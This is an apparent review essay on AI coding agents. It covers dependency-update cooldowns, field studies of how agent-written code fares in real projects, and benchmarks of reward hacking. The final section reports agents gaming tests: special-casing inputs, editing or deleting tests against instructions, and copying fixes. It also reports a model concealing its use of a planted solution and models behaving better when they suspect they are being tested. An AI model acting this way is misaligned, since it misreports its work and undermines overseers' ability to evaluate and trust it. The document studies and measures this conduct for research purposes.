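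*An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,462 popular repositories that used Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing dependency updates. Only 135 of them (9%) had set a cooldown delay by the end of April 2026, most often seven days. None had abandoned the feature altogether. Tanaka and colleagues could establish the reasons for 92 of them, and 83 of those cited security.

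Since July 14, 2026, Dependabot has by default waited three days after a release before proposing an ordinary update (GitHub, *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown*, 2026). It still proposes security fixes immediately. Delaying those too would leave projects with known vulnerabilities for three more days, even though a fix was available.

Delaying the installation of new releases mostly holds back harmless ones. *Nothing Installs at Our Company Until It's a Week Old* (Jurković, 2026) describes a company whose seven-day rule blocked 71 downloads in its first twelve days. All the ones Jurković checked were normal releases.

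Waiting also doesn't help against malware that goes unnoticed for longer than the waiting period. Arghire (2026), in *Long-Running NPM Malware Campaign Accumulates 40,000 Downloads*, reports on eight malicious packages that attackers had been publishing since August 2023. A seven-day rule would have let in any of them that went undetected for more than a week. GitHub warns that waiting doesn't stop dormant backdoors or maintainers who sabotage their own packages either.

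### One choice, three verdicts

An invented example shows how the policies conflict. Suppose an agent needs a package that has these three releases:

| Release | Age | What anyone could know at that moment |
|---|---|---|
| 4.2.0 | 90 days | It has a security hole, disclosed yesterday |
| 4.2.1 | 1 day | It repairs the hole |
| 4.3.0 | 2 hours | Nothing bad so far |

The grade for each choice depends on the rule:

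| Agent's choice | Latest release only | No known holes | Seven-day delay, except for security fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.2.0 | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| 4.2.1 | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| 4.3.0 | Pass | Pass | Fail |

YUL applies the first rule, and Singla and colleagues' field study applied the second. Under either rule, choosing 4.3.0 would not count against an agent, even if that version later turned out to contain malicious code. A seven-day delay with no exceptions would lead the agent to choose 4.2.0, which has a known vulnerability.

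The third rule seems the most sensible for most projects, but a team that reviews each new release itself may have no reason to wait. Another team may need a bug fix that no advisory mentions, and may reasonably accept the risk of using a release that is two hours old.

### What a benchmark has to record

To grade such choices fairly, a benchmark needs to preserve what the agent could have known when it made them:

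- **The time of the choice and the releases available then.** The age of each release matters to the hour, because a poisoned one may last only two or three.
- **The advisories published by that time.** A benchmark can report later discoveries as well, but should keep them apart. An agent can make a reasonable choice and be unlucky.
- **The project's policy.** This includes the length of any delay, the exceptions, and whether the agent was able to see the rule.
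- **The declared version and the installed one.** A range such as `>=2.31.0` allows the latest release, but a lockfile, which fixes exact versions, may still install an older one.
- **The agent's commands.** Twist and Zhang found that agents specified a version for 75% of the dependencies they added. The manifest alone does not reveal whether a number came from the registry or from memory.

DepDec-Bench's design already includes a reference date and a saved copy of the advisories. These cover known vulnerabilities but not recently poisoned packages, and even older malware may have no advisory. eSecurity Planet's *Malicious npm Packages Hit 40,000 Downloads as Advisory Gaps Persist* (2026) reports such gaps for the eight packages that Arghire describes. A benchmark that relied on advisories alone could give full marks to an agent that installs malware.

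The age of a release can also be ambiguous. For GitHub Actions, Dependabot counts from the date of the underlying commit, not from publication. Code committed 100 days ago and released yesterday would therefore pass a rule that requires releases to be at least seven days old. A benchmark has to count from either the commit or the publication date and do the same for every agent.

### Older versions chosen on purpose

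An older version is sometimes the right choice because the latest one does not work with the rest of the project. In the YUL experiment, both agents used version 0.24 of golang.org/x/tools, a package of tools for Go code, because later releases needed a newer version of Go than the machine had. In a Kotlin project for Java 7, they usually chose Kotlin 1.5.32 or 1.6.21. DeepSeek found a suitable version by building the project with successively older releases until one worked.

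Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that these choices were deliberate but still count them as stale. The Go package and the Kotlin project could account for up to six of Opus's 12 stale runs outside GitHub Actions. If they account for six, Opus's accidental staleness rate outside GitHub Actions would be about 5%, not 10%.

The same problem affects the correction rates, because a run counts as corrected if it ends on the latest release, whether or not that release suits the project. Both of Opus's stale Go runs with YUL installed ended on the latest release. If they involved the same package, YUL may have forced the project onto a newer version of Go, a poor result for anyone who had to support the older one.

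A benchmark could test these choices by trying to build the project with newer releases. The agent would get credit if the constraint was real and it had picked the newest safe release that met it. This would also distinguish between the two Kotlin answers, since at most one can be the newest release that works with Java 7.

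## What happens to agent code in real projects

Most of the evidence so far comes from tasks that researchers set. In real projects, people run the code that agents write, and other programmers may have to work with it for years. Records of this work can show problems that take too long to appear in a benchmark, but they are harder to interpret because nobody controls who writes which code.

As with the dependency changes, agents may work on different tasks than people do, perhaps easier ones. Developers also edit agents' code before merging it. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) describes an audit of 325 merged pull requests that AIDev attributes to agents. The agent alone made the substantive changes in 67.1% of them, people and the agent shared the work in 21.8%, and people made the changes in 6.2%.

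The "human" pull requests have labeling errors too. From a sample of 200, Rahman and colleagues estimate that 21% came from automation bots, mostly ones that update dependencies. Another 5.5% showed signs of an AI tool that AIDev had missed. The bots have little effect on studies that count lines, because they added only 676 of the 378,756 lines in the human group. AI tools that leave no trace are a bigger problem, because their code stays in the human group and makes the human and agent groups look more alike than they are.

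### Five agents compared with people

*Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) compared the 33,596 agent pull requests in AIDev-pop with 4,027 human ones from 810 repositories where agents were also active. For 8,933 pull requests in Python, JavaScript or TypeScript, a program measured the structure of the added lines and searched them for code smells. Maintainability smells were TODO notes and lines longer than 120 characters. Security smells were patterns such as a password written into the code.

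Every measure differed significantly between the five agents and people (p < 0.001), but with this many pull requests even tiny differences are statistically significant. The effect size ε² is more useful because it is roughly the share of the variation in pull requests' ranks that is associated with who wrote them.

| Measure | ε² | Main contrast |
|---|---|---|
| Deepest nesting | 0.013 | Median of 4 levels for Claude Code, 3 for everyone else |
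| Branching keywords per line | 0.011 | Highest for Claude Code, at 0.063 |
| Share of comment lines | 0.097 | Median of 7.6% for Claude Code, 6.5% for Copilot and 4.2% for Cursor, but zero for Codex, Devin and people |
| Maintainability smells per 100 lines | 0.052 | Fewer for Codex than for people |
| Security smells per 100 lines | 0.005 | Slightly more for Claude Code than for people |

Authorship accounts for only about 1% of the variation in nesting and branching. By the formula for ε², even a difference that accounted for less than 0.1% would have been statistically significant at the 5% level.

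Claude Code's deeper nesting may largely reflect the size of its changes. Its median pull request changed 495 lines, compared with 52 for people, and the measure uses only the deepest line, so a larger change is more likely to include a deep one. Size may also explain why 9.5% of Claude Code's pull requests had at least one security smell. Across all agents, 2.9% did, compared with 4.6% for people, and the agents' advantage was concentrated in the largest pull requests.

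Kraishan also followed merged pull requests for 90 days. In the table, δ is the chance that a random agent pull request needed more follow-up commits per changed line than a random human one, minus the chance that it needed fewer. By convention, values between −0.147 and 0.147 are negligible.

| Author | Merged | Reverted within 90 days | Odds ratio for reverts (95% interval) | Follow-up per line (δ) |
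|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 83% | 6.1% | 0.50 (0.44–0.57) | Same as people |
| Devin | 54% | 14.5% | 1.31 (1.11–1.54) | Same as people |
| Copilot | 43% | 12.5% | 1.10 (0.93–1.31) | −0.16 |
| Cursor | 65% | 11.4% | 1.00 (0.79–1.25) | −0.08 |
| Claude Code | 59% | 10.5% | 0.90 (0.60–1.36) | −0.33 |
| People | 76% | 11.5% | | |

Kraishan concludes that no agent creates more maintenance per line than people do and that agents differ more from one another than from people. Both conclusions depend on how the study measured maintenance.

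Claude Code's δ of −0.33 is the largest effect, but it mostly comes from dividing the number of follow-up commits by the size of the change. The medians were 5.3 follow-up commits per 100 lines for people and 0.5 for Claude Code, while the difference in follow-up commits per change was negligible. For example, if a 52-line change and a 495-line change each need three follow-up commits, their rates are 5.8 and 0.6 per 100 lines.

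The revert rates have other problems. Kraishan looked at later commits to the file that each pull request changed most, and flagged any whose message resembled a revert. A flagged commit may have undone somebody else's change, especially in a busy file. Also, at least 58% of the 23,248 agent pull requests in the revert figures came from outside the 810 repositories that supplied the human ones, since those repositories supplied only 9,750 of all the agent pull requests in the study. Codex's rate could be low partly because its pull requests came from projects where reverts are rare.

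Different merge rates also complicate the comparison. Projects rejected more than half of Copilot's pull requests but less than a fifth of Codex's, so Copilot's merged code had passed a stricter filter.

### How long agent-written code survives

Another way to study maintenance is to record how long each line lasts before someone changes or deletes it, but such studies have produced conflicting results. According to Rahman and colleagues, Popescu and colleagues found that human code lasted longer than code from each of five agents. Xia and Miller found no significant difference in how long code lasted, but they found that agent code needed more bug fixes.

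Rahman and colleagues analyzed the same code in 88 ways to see how much of the disagreement comes from differences in method. The code comprised 644,177 lines from 2,794 pull requests in 215 repositories, all merged before August 2025. They followed every line until the end of 2025, at least five months after it was merged. They analyzed Devin separately from Copilot, Codex, Cursor and Claude Code because developers usually delegate whole tasks to Devin and supervise the others more closely.

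Later commits modified 21.5% of Devin's lines, 20.1% of the other agents' and 25.0% of people's. Rahman and colleagues summarize such differences as hazard ratios, which compare how likely agent and human lines are to be modified on a given day if nobody has modified them yet. A ratio of 0.8 means that an agent's line is 20% less likely to be modified that day than a human's, and a ratio of 1.5 means that it is 50% more likely.

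For Devin, the verdict changes with the method:

| Analysis | Hazard ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Each line counts once | 0.90 | 0.43–1.89 |
| Each pull request counts once | 1.19 | 0.91–1.55 |
| Each block of adjacent lines counts once | 1.56 | 1.07–2.28 |
| Each line, without Devin's largest pull request | 1.42 | 0.87–2.34 |
| Each line, only pull requests with at least eight months of follow-up | 1.70 | 1.00–2.90 |
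| Each line, with bundled and generated files kept | 0.39 | 0.15–1.04 |
| Each line, compared only within the same repository | 1.06 | Includes 1 |

Devin's code seems to last slightly longer than human code when each line counts equally, but for clearly less time when each block does. One pull request to pdfme, a tool for making PDFs, explains most of the difference between these results. It added 36,537 lines, or 41.7% of all Devin's lines in the study, and people modified only 4.8% of them. Without it, the modified share of Devin's lines rises from 21.5% to about 33%, well above the 25.0% for human code. The pdfme pull request has little influence when each pull request counts equally, because it is one of 412.

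Thirty days after merging, 88.2% of Devin's lines and 90.4% of human lines were still untouched. The order reversed after about 45 to 60 days, and Devin's share of untouched lines was higher for most of the following months. A one-month study would therefore find that Devin's code was modified sooner, while a five-month study could find the opposite.

A longer window can also change the sample. Requiring eight months of follow-up excludes 142 of Devin's pull requests, including the pdfme one, because they are too recent, and the hazard ratio jumps to 1.70. When Rahman and colleagues cut the follow-up for the remaining pull requests back to five months, the ratio stayed at 1.72, so the jump came from dropping the recent pull requests rather than from the extra months.

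Devin's code will look short-lived if its users happen to work on fast-changing projects. Comparing lines only within the same repository avoids this problem and moves Devin's ratio to 1.06. But only 31 repositories contained both Devin's code and human code, so this comparison could miss a sizable difference.

The human group must also include only code that people maintain. Nearly all the bundled and generated lines in the original data came from human pull requests, and most of those lines were in one file. Tools rewrite such files whole, so keeping them raises the share of human lines modified from 25.0% to 46.5% and makes Devin's code appear to last much longer than human code.

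One commit often changes hundreds of lines in a repository, so those lines are not independent evidence. Treating them as independent made the interval for Devin's ratio about 50 times too narrow. When Rahman and colleagues analyzed the lines this way, Devin's code was modified significantly sooner in 15 of the 22 comparisons across repositories. After they accounted for lines being changed together, this was true in only 3, no more than they got after shuffling the authorship labels at random.

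The results for the other four agents were more consistent. Their hazard ratio was 0.89 when each line counted once, 0.72 for pull requests and 0.83 for blocks. Their code appeared to change sooner only in analyses that counted blocks and tracked each line by its line number. That tracking method is unreliable because a line gets a new number whenever someone adds text above it. About two thirds of the modifications it recorded had not happened.

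Some real modifications are also trivial. In the lingo.dev project, one commit changed 128 of Devin's lines to fix the code style, and 111 of those changes altered only names, values or formatting. When Rahman and colleagues repeated the analysis without such edits, the ratio for the four supervised agents within the same repository was 0.72, with an interval of 0.48 to 0.92. That is reasonable evidence that their merged code lasts longer than human code. Copilot contributed the largest share of the four agents' lines, about 38%.

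A line of code may survive because it is correct, because nobody uses the feature, or because nobody dares to touch it, so longer survival doesn't necessarily mean better code. Knowing why code was later changed would be more informative, but the reasons are hard to measure, and many studies infer them from keywords in commit messages. On 618 commits that a person had labeled, keyword rules agreed poorly with the labels (Cohen's kappa of 0.38), while three language models did about as well as a second person would (0.69 to 0.72). The keyword rules' labels suggested that people modify Devin's code for different reasons than human-written code, but the language models' labels did not.

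### More code without more finished work

Studies of merged code miss the work that goes into getting it merged. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) measured that work at 718 firms that use Jellyfish, a service for tracking what engineering teams do. The data cover about 300 million events from January 2021 to March 2026, including code changes, reviews, meetings and tasks in the issue tracker Jira.

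The study used a difference-in-differences design. Suppose a firm resolves 100 issues a month before it adopts agents and 115 afterwards, while a similar firm without agents goes from 100 to 110 over the same period. The estimated effect of the agents is the difference between the two increases, or 5 issues a month. Firms adopted agents at different times, so those that had not yet adopted them could serve as the comparison for those that had.

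This works only if both groups would have followed similar paths without agents. Chen and Stratton argue that they would have, because the timing depends heavily on security checks, legal approval and pilot projects, which take longer at some firms for reasons unrelated to growth. But a firm that gets through these steps quickly may be better managed or may be changing other things at the same time.

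After adopting agents, firms produced 30% more lines of code, 20% more commits and 23% more pull requests. The numbers of resolved issues and completed projects rose slightly, but not significantly, and the estimates rule out an increase of more than 12%. Firms may have been tackling bigger issues, which would hide a real gain. Chen and Stratton tested this by predicting how long each issue would take an engineer, and found no change in the average predicted time.

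They instead attribute the missing output to code review, which took longer and led to requests for changes on more pull requests. Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an AI-written article, reports the paper's finding that review time rose by 49% and the share of pull requests on which reviewers requested changes rose from 13% to about 25%. That share doesn't show whether each pull request needed more rounds of changes.

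These figures may explain why output hardly rose. For every 100 pull requests before adoption, reviewers requested changes on 13 and accepted 87 without changes. After adoption there were 123, and reviewers requested changes on about 25% of them, or 31, and accepted the other 92. The number accepted without changes therefore grew by only about 6%, while the number sent back more than doubled. This calculation is approximate because the figures are averages across firms.

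Lower-quality drafts would explain the extra requests, and the average pull request did not get significantly larger, so size is not the reason. But there are other explanations:

- **Stricter rules.** A junior engineer told Chen and Stratton that their firm began to require senior approval for AI-generated code after it caused outages. Reviewers might then have requested more changes to code of the same quality.
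- **Automated reviewers.** Pipeline Mag reports that comments per pull request rose by 35% and that AI tools wrote 23.3% of review comments. If the count includes those comments and there were few before adoption, people wrote only about 4% more comments than before (1.35 × 0.767 = 1.04).
- **A limited supply of work.** The number of issues a team can resolve depends on how many its managers open. A team that finishes early might spend the time on improvements that nobody enters in Jira.

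The figures above come from the August version of Chen and Stratton's paper. The November update covers 655 firms and 720,542 engineers up to August 2026, according to *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026).

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), a study of more than 100,000 GitHub developers, also found that gains shrank between writing code and finishing work. It estimates that autocomplete, interactive agents and autonomous agents together increased commits by 180%, but projects by only 50% and releases by 30%. These effects may be much larger than those measured across whole firms because the study compared matched developers, while a firm's average includes engineers who rarely use the tools.

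### Project quality after adoption

Unlike these two productivity studies, *Does AI-Assisted Coding Deliver?* (2025) examined the code itself. It used a difference-in-differences design on repositories that adopted the coding tool Cursor at different times. Development sped up a lot at first, but the gain did not last. Code complexity and static-analysis warnings, which flag suspicious patterns in code, increased and stayed high. Development slowed after these increases, which suggests that some of the early speed was gained in ways that slowed later work.

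This is the most direct field evidence that adopting an agent can harm maintainability, and it fits what one would expect from technical debt. However, developers may install Cursor because they are about to start something large. The project would then get a burst of commits, a lasting increase in complexity from the new feature, and a return to its usual pace, whatever tool they used. Comparing it with other projects helps only if those projects were also about to start something similar.

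It is also hard to tell when a project adopts an agent. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) applies a similar design to autonomous agents and dates adoption from a repository's first agent-written pull request in AIDev. If developers had already used an agent on their own machines, the "before" period would include some agent use, which would tend to shrink any measured effect.

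### Where the studies agree and conflict

In the productivity studies, developers write more code with agents, but the amount of work they finish grows much less. The studies differ on how much it grows. Demirer and colleagues found 30% more releases, while Chen and Stratton rule out an increase of more than 12% in resolved issues. The two studies cover different people and count different things, so both results could be right.

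Kraishan and Rahman's team both found that projects do not quickly discard most merged agent code. Kraishan found that the files Copilot had changed needed little later work, and an earlier study by Rahman's team attributed the longer survival of agent code mainly to Copilot and Codex. But all of these studies used AIDev data from largely the same months, so they do not independently confirm each other.

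Findings also differ on who maintains agent code. Rahman and colleagues found that people make most of the later changes under every counting method they used, but they cite a study by Takerngsaksiri and colleagues in which the agent that wrote the code made 69.6% of the follow-up fixes. That study counted only verified bug fixes within 30 days, so agents might do much of the early repair while people do most of the later work.

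The Cursor study found a lasting increase in complexity, whereas Kraishan found almost no structural difference between agents' pull requests and people's. Both findings can be true if projects simply merge more code. A project that adds 30% more code of the same quality will also add about 30% more warnings and branches.

Similarly, agents' drafts could be worse than people's even though their merged code holds up about as well. If reviewers send back nearly twice the share of agents' pull requests as of people's and get the faults fixed, the merged code will look normal in any study that starts at the merge. The reviewers would spend extra time, but AIDev does not record review time for its human pull requests. To test this, researchers would have to follow the same changes from the agent's first draft through review and for months after merging.

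## When agents satisfy the tests without doing the task

Most of the agent code discussed so far was a real attempt at the task, even when it was wrong or badly designed. But agents can score well on tests without doing what the user asked. Researchers call this reward hacking. The name comes from training, where a model earns rewards for high scores and may learn to get them in ways its developers did not intend.

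The date bug illustrates the range. Suppose the agent can see the tests, as it usually can in a real project.

| What the agent does | In the date example | Result on new timestamps |
|---|---|---|
| Overfits to the visible tests | Handles only the formats that appear in them | Some fail |
| Special-cases the test inputs | Recognizes the tests' timestamps and returns stored answers | Nearly all fail |
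| Interferes with the tests | Changes what the tests accept | The bug is still there |
| Writes honest but costly code | Writes a correct parser although dateutil is in the manifest | All work |

Only the last agent does the task, and its patch is a failure of judgment alone.

Overfitting is hard to distinguish from an honest failure. An agent may know that its code covers only the tested cases, or it may have tried to write a general solution and missed something. An agent can also copy a finished fix that it happens to find, for example in the project's history. The code may be excellent, but the score is then weak evidence that the agent could have written it itself.

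### Tasks that no honest patch can pass

One way to detect gaming is to make honest success impossible. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) uses 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 103 from LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest problems. A language model changed the tests to contradict the task descriptions. If the description says a function should return 4, the "one-off" version of the test requires 5, and the "conflicting" version requires both 4 and 5. An agent that follows the description fails, so the ideal score is 0%.

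For the SWE-bench tasks, the researchers discarded any altered tests that the golden patch or an empty patch could pass. Agents could read and edit the tests, but the researchers instructed them in the prompt not to change the tests, and to stop and explain if they found a flaw. Agents could submit up to ten times and received feedback on failures.

GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones. Claude Opus 4.1 and o3 passed 50% and 49% of the conflicting tasks. Models cheated much less on the contest problems, where GPT-5 passed only 2.9% of the one-off versions. Agents cheated more on the impossible versions of easy SWE-bench tasks than on those of hard ones, perhaps because even a shortcut requires some understanding of the code.

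Models differed in how they cheated. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests. GPT-5 and o3 also special-cased inputs, made the same call return different results at different times, or changed what the program treated as equal.

A pass always violates the instructions, but a user wouldn't always regret it. In one scikit-learn task, the altered test required two references to the same class to be different, which is impossible. Claude Sonnet 3.7 corrected the test, against an explicit order, and added a comment explaining the change.

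The method also misses agents that try to cheat and fail. It doesn't measure how often agents cheat when they could succeed honestly, as they usually can. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) measures this with realistic multi-step tasks that have both an honest solution and a shortcut.

### The gap between visible and held-out tests

A second method gives the agent one set of tests to work with and keeps another for grading. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, define the gap as

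Δ = (share of visible tests passed) − (share of held-out tests passed).

Suppose a date library has 50 visible tests and 40 held-out ones, and three agents write these programs:

| Program | Visible tests | Held-out tests | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored answers to the visible tests | 50 of 50 (100%) | 2 of 40 (5%) | 95 points |
| General parser that mishandles leap years | 50 of 50 (100%) | 36 of 40 (90%) | 10 points |
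| Unfinished parser | 20 of 50 (40%) | 4 of 40 (10%) | 30 points |

Only the first program games the tests, yet the unfinished parser has the second-largest gap. For this reason, *Countdown-Code* (2026) calculates the rate of reward hacking only among solutions that pass the visible tests. It also uses a monitor to check for copied test values or hardcoded answers, because a program that doesn't game the tests can still fail a held-out test.

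SpecBench's 30 tasks range from a small parser to an operating system kernel whose reference version has about 110,000 lines. The visible tests check features one at a time, and the held-out tests combine them, which can produce a gap between the two scores even when the agent isn't gaming the tests. For example, if a program handles each feature correctly 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it passes about 81% (0.95⁴) of the held-out tests that combine four features, a gap of 14 points.

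Every model passed nearly all the visible tests, but Claude Code with Opus 4.6 had gaps of roughly 43–48 points. Large gaps were more common in large programs. The 90th percentile gap rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the size of the reference program, although the fit was loose (R² = 0.21).

In the most extreme case, Codex first wrote a real C compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. A later version stored the expected outputs in a 2,900-line table and passed 97% of the visible tests but none of the held-out ones. The program directing the search kept the later version because it selected versions by their score on the visible tests.

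Zhao and colleagues call any positive gap reward hacking, but found deliberate exploits were rare. More often, agents wrote separate code for each feature and the pieces did not work together. One database program passed 100% of the visible tests and 35% of the held-out ones because the code for grouping results could not find columns from a second table.

Part of the gap probably comes from agents being unable to do the work rather than choosing to skip it. If the gap arose only because agents aimed at incomplete tests, showing them tests of combined features should close it. With those tests, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the database task, but it grew by 25 points on the C compiler and barely changed on several other tasks.

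### Inspecting edits and transcripts

The third method is to look at what the agent did. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave agents 154 hard contest problems in folders that also contained most of the tests and the script that ran them. It held back the remaining tests, checked for edits to the test files and had language models judge the solutions. People then reviewed the flagged cases.

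The table covers the 145 problems with sound tests. Codex used GPT-5, Claude Code used Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini CLI used Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Outcome | Codex | Claude Code | Gemini CLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and correct | 77.2% | 42.1% | 58.6% |
| Honest but incorrect | 21.4% | 35.2% | 37.2% |
| Special-cased the tests | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0% |
| Altered the test procedure | 0% | 0% | 0.7% |
| Partial method that fits many tests | 0.7% | 20.7% | 0% |
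| Deleted the test script afterwards | 0% | 0% | 3.4% |

On the other nine problems, the tests were wrong or rejected some valid answers. Codex special-cased the tests on four of them, Claude Code on three and Gemini CLI on two. Nine problems are too few for precise rates, but the increase is large for all three agents. An agent may special-case an overly strict test because a correct program can fail it.

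Claude Code's reward hacking rate depends heavily on whether these partial methods count. Gabor and colleagues don't count them, since they may be the best an agent could do in its ten minutes. Claude Code produced 30 such solutions in 145 attempts (20.7%), and 24 of them failed the visible tests. If we combine them with special-casing, the rate is 33 of 145 attempts (23%). Among the 70 attempts that passed the visible tests, it is 7 (10%).

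Held-out tests failed some honest solutions and passed some partial ones. Across all 154 problems, the agents wrote 14 solutions that passed the visible tests but failed a held-out one, and four of those were honest programs that were too slow or missed an edge case. Three of Claude Code's partial methods passed every test, including the held-out ones.

The LLM judges did better. On the problems with sound tests, GPT-5 raised one false alarm and missed no known case. But people reviewed only 27 solutions, nearly all of them flagged by at least one detector, so a case that every detector missed would not appear in these figures.

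Violations are harder to detect in real codebases than in contest problems. When Zhong and colleagues asked two Claude models to find known violations in transcripts, the models caught 86–89% on contest problems but only 42–65% on SWE-bench tasks. One task was to make Django prefer a new setting name over an outdated one. Claude Opus 4.1 instead made the code prefer the outdated name, as the altered test required, and the judge accepted its explanation that this was for backward compatibility.

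Voting may make a judge more consistent. In *hungry hungry reward hackers and how we catch them*, GPT-5 graded each solution to a set of code-optimization tasks several times, and the majority verdict counted. The judge labeled about 30% of solutions by 2025 models as reward hacks. The researchers tuned the system on hundreds of detected cases they had checked by hand, which helps reduce false alarms but gives less information about hacks the judge missed.

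*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) detects cheating without a judge's opinion. It plants solutions and tests in a directory that the agent should not use, so any access to that directory is unambiguous evidence of cheating. The benchmark can't detect other kinds of cheating, so its cheating rates are minimums.

### Whether rates have fallen

Newer Claude models game tests less on several measures. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (one model with different safeguards) reports how often cheating earned a reward during training. *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of an earlier card, gives results on impossible coding tasks. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports early results from a benchmark of honeypots, which are tasks with a deliberately tempting shortcut.

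| Measure | Comparison | Newer or better model |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarded cheating in training on coding tasks | 0.12–0.44% (Opus 4.6 through Fable 5) | 0.06% (Mythos 5.1) |
| Final report contradicts what the model did | 0.59% (Opus 4.6) | 0.18% (Mythos 5.1) |
| Passing impossible coding tasks | 45.0% (Opus 4.6) | 37.5% (Mythos Preview) |
| Taking the shortcut in honeypots | About 30% (Opus 5.5) | About 10% (Fable 5.2) |

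The 0.06% figure is much less impressive next to the rate of attempts. In training environments shared by Mythos 5.1 and other recent models, a judge flagged attempts to find answers or hidden tests in roughly 20–28% of each model's episodes. Mythos 5.1 had the lowest rate. Rewarded cheating depends on both how often a model makes these attempts and how well the environment blocks them. The judge was also a Claude model, and Anthropic warns that whether an attempt is bad often depends on context.

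Another test in the same card left a solution in the agent's working environment. Mythos 5.1 used it without telling the user 70.1% of the time. That rate was lower than Opus 5's, but not significantly different from those of three other recent models.

Models may also behave better when they suspect they are being tested. In one honeypot, peralice added a line stating that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behavior. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 also exploited a flawed grader in an ordinary benchmark task. These results are tentative and come from a few days' work, but they suggest that Fable 5.2's low cheating rate in honeypots may not hold in normal use.

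Anthropic's audits give some support to this concern. According to the company's judge, awareness of being tested shaped a choice by Mythos 5.2 in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 32–36% for three earlier models (cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*). The company did not report whether this awareness made behavior better or worse.

Outside Anthropic's models, the evidence for a decline is weaker. Gabor and colleagues added models up to GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 in 2026 and found no significant trend, except a fall among Anthropic's reasoning models. They caution that models may now be gaming harder problems than the ones they tested. In a June 2026 evaluation by METR, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested on the same software tasks. Rogero (2026) cites this result in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a review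 for MIRI, which campaigns on AI risk.

Studies also report different results on whether more capable models game tests more. Zhong and colleagues generally found that they do, while Zhao and colleagues found smaller gaps in stronger models. These results are compatible because a stronger model leaves fewer features broken, which shrinks the gap, but may also be better at getting around an impossible test.

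Copied solutions have become a serious problem for benchmark scores. In June 2026, Cursor, which sells a coding tool, had an agent audit runs on SWE-bench Pro. The agent judged that Opus 4.8 had retrieved 63% of its successful fixes instead of working them out. When Cursor sealed the project history and restricted internet access, Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own Composer 2.5 fell from 74.7% to 54.0%.

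Opus 4.8 could apparently have written most of those fixes itself. Retrieved fixes accounted for about 55 points of its original score (63% of 87.1), but its score fell by only 14 points without access to them. If the restrictions stopped all copying and did not lower the score in any other way, the model could solve about three quarters of those tasks unaided.

### What lowers the rate, and at what cost

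Clear instructions can greatly reduce cheating on simple tasks. Zhong and colleagues tried four prompts on the conflicting contest problems. The loosest told models to follow the specification and pass all the tests. The strictest told them to stop and explain if the tests were wrong, and not to force the code to pass. GPT-5's cheating rate was 92% at worst and 1% with the strictest prompt, while o3's fell from over 85% to 33%. The prompts did not significantly affect success on the ordinary problems.

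The effect was much smaller in real codebases. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, a strict prompt lowered GPT-5's rate from 66% to 54% and Opus 4.1's from 55% to 50%. Simply forbidding cheating may do even less. In METR tests from 2025 that Rogero reproduces, a model cheated in 80% of runs with the original prompt, 80% with "Please do not cheat" and 95% when told to use only methods the designer probably intended.

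Newer models may be better at following instructions not to game tests. In *Reward Hacking*, a prompt against gaming reduced Mythos Preview's gaming rate on impossible coding tasks from 37.5% to 20.0%, and Opus 4.6's from 45.0% to 37.5%.

Letting agents end a task by flagging it for a person worked better for some models. When Zhong and colleagues added this option, GPT-5's cheating rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9%, and o3's fell from 49% to 12%. Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. The option slightly reduced success on ordinary tasks, possibly because agents sometimes gave up on work they could have finished. In a real project, someone would also have to respond to the flags.

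Restricting access to the tests has a different set of costs:

- **Hiding the tests** brought cheating close to zero but also lowered success on the ordinary tasks. An honest agent also loses any requirements that appear only in the tests.
- **Making the tests read-only** preserved ordinary success and stopped agents from editing them. This helped most with Opus 4.1, which mainly cheated that way. It did not stop special-casing.
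- **Allowing only one submission** reduced the average cheating rate on conflicting tasks from 38% to 33%, and ordinary success from 83% to 80%.

Whether limiting agents to a single submission is worthwhile depends on how often tests contradict the task. If they did so in 5 of 100 tasks, the limit would prevent about 0.25 violations and lose about 2.85 ordinary successes, or about 11 successes lost for each violation prevented. A team that can review suspicious patches would probably prefer to keep the feedback from repeated submissions.

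Cutting off internet access to stop agents from copying answers also prevents them from reading documentation or looking up a package's current version. Partial blocks may not work. Rogero reports that when the developers of Qwen blocked certain GitHub actions, their agents tried to reach the same material with other commands.

### Gaming and ordinary engineering choices

None of these studies compares how often a model games tests with how well it chooses among honest solutions. It is plausible that models that game tests more often also choose worse. An agent that treats passing the tests as the goal has little reason to check whether dateutil is already in the manifest, and training that rewards test results could encourage both habits.

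The closest evidence is the database program in SpecBench. Its separate pieces of code had no shared way of keeping track of tables and columns, which was poor design and also caused it to fail the held-out tests. A maintainer would have to rebuild much of it before adding a feature. But Zhao and colleagues found this kind of failure more often in weaker models, and a model that lacks the skill to design a database would produce the same code even if it had no tendency to game tests.

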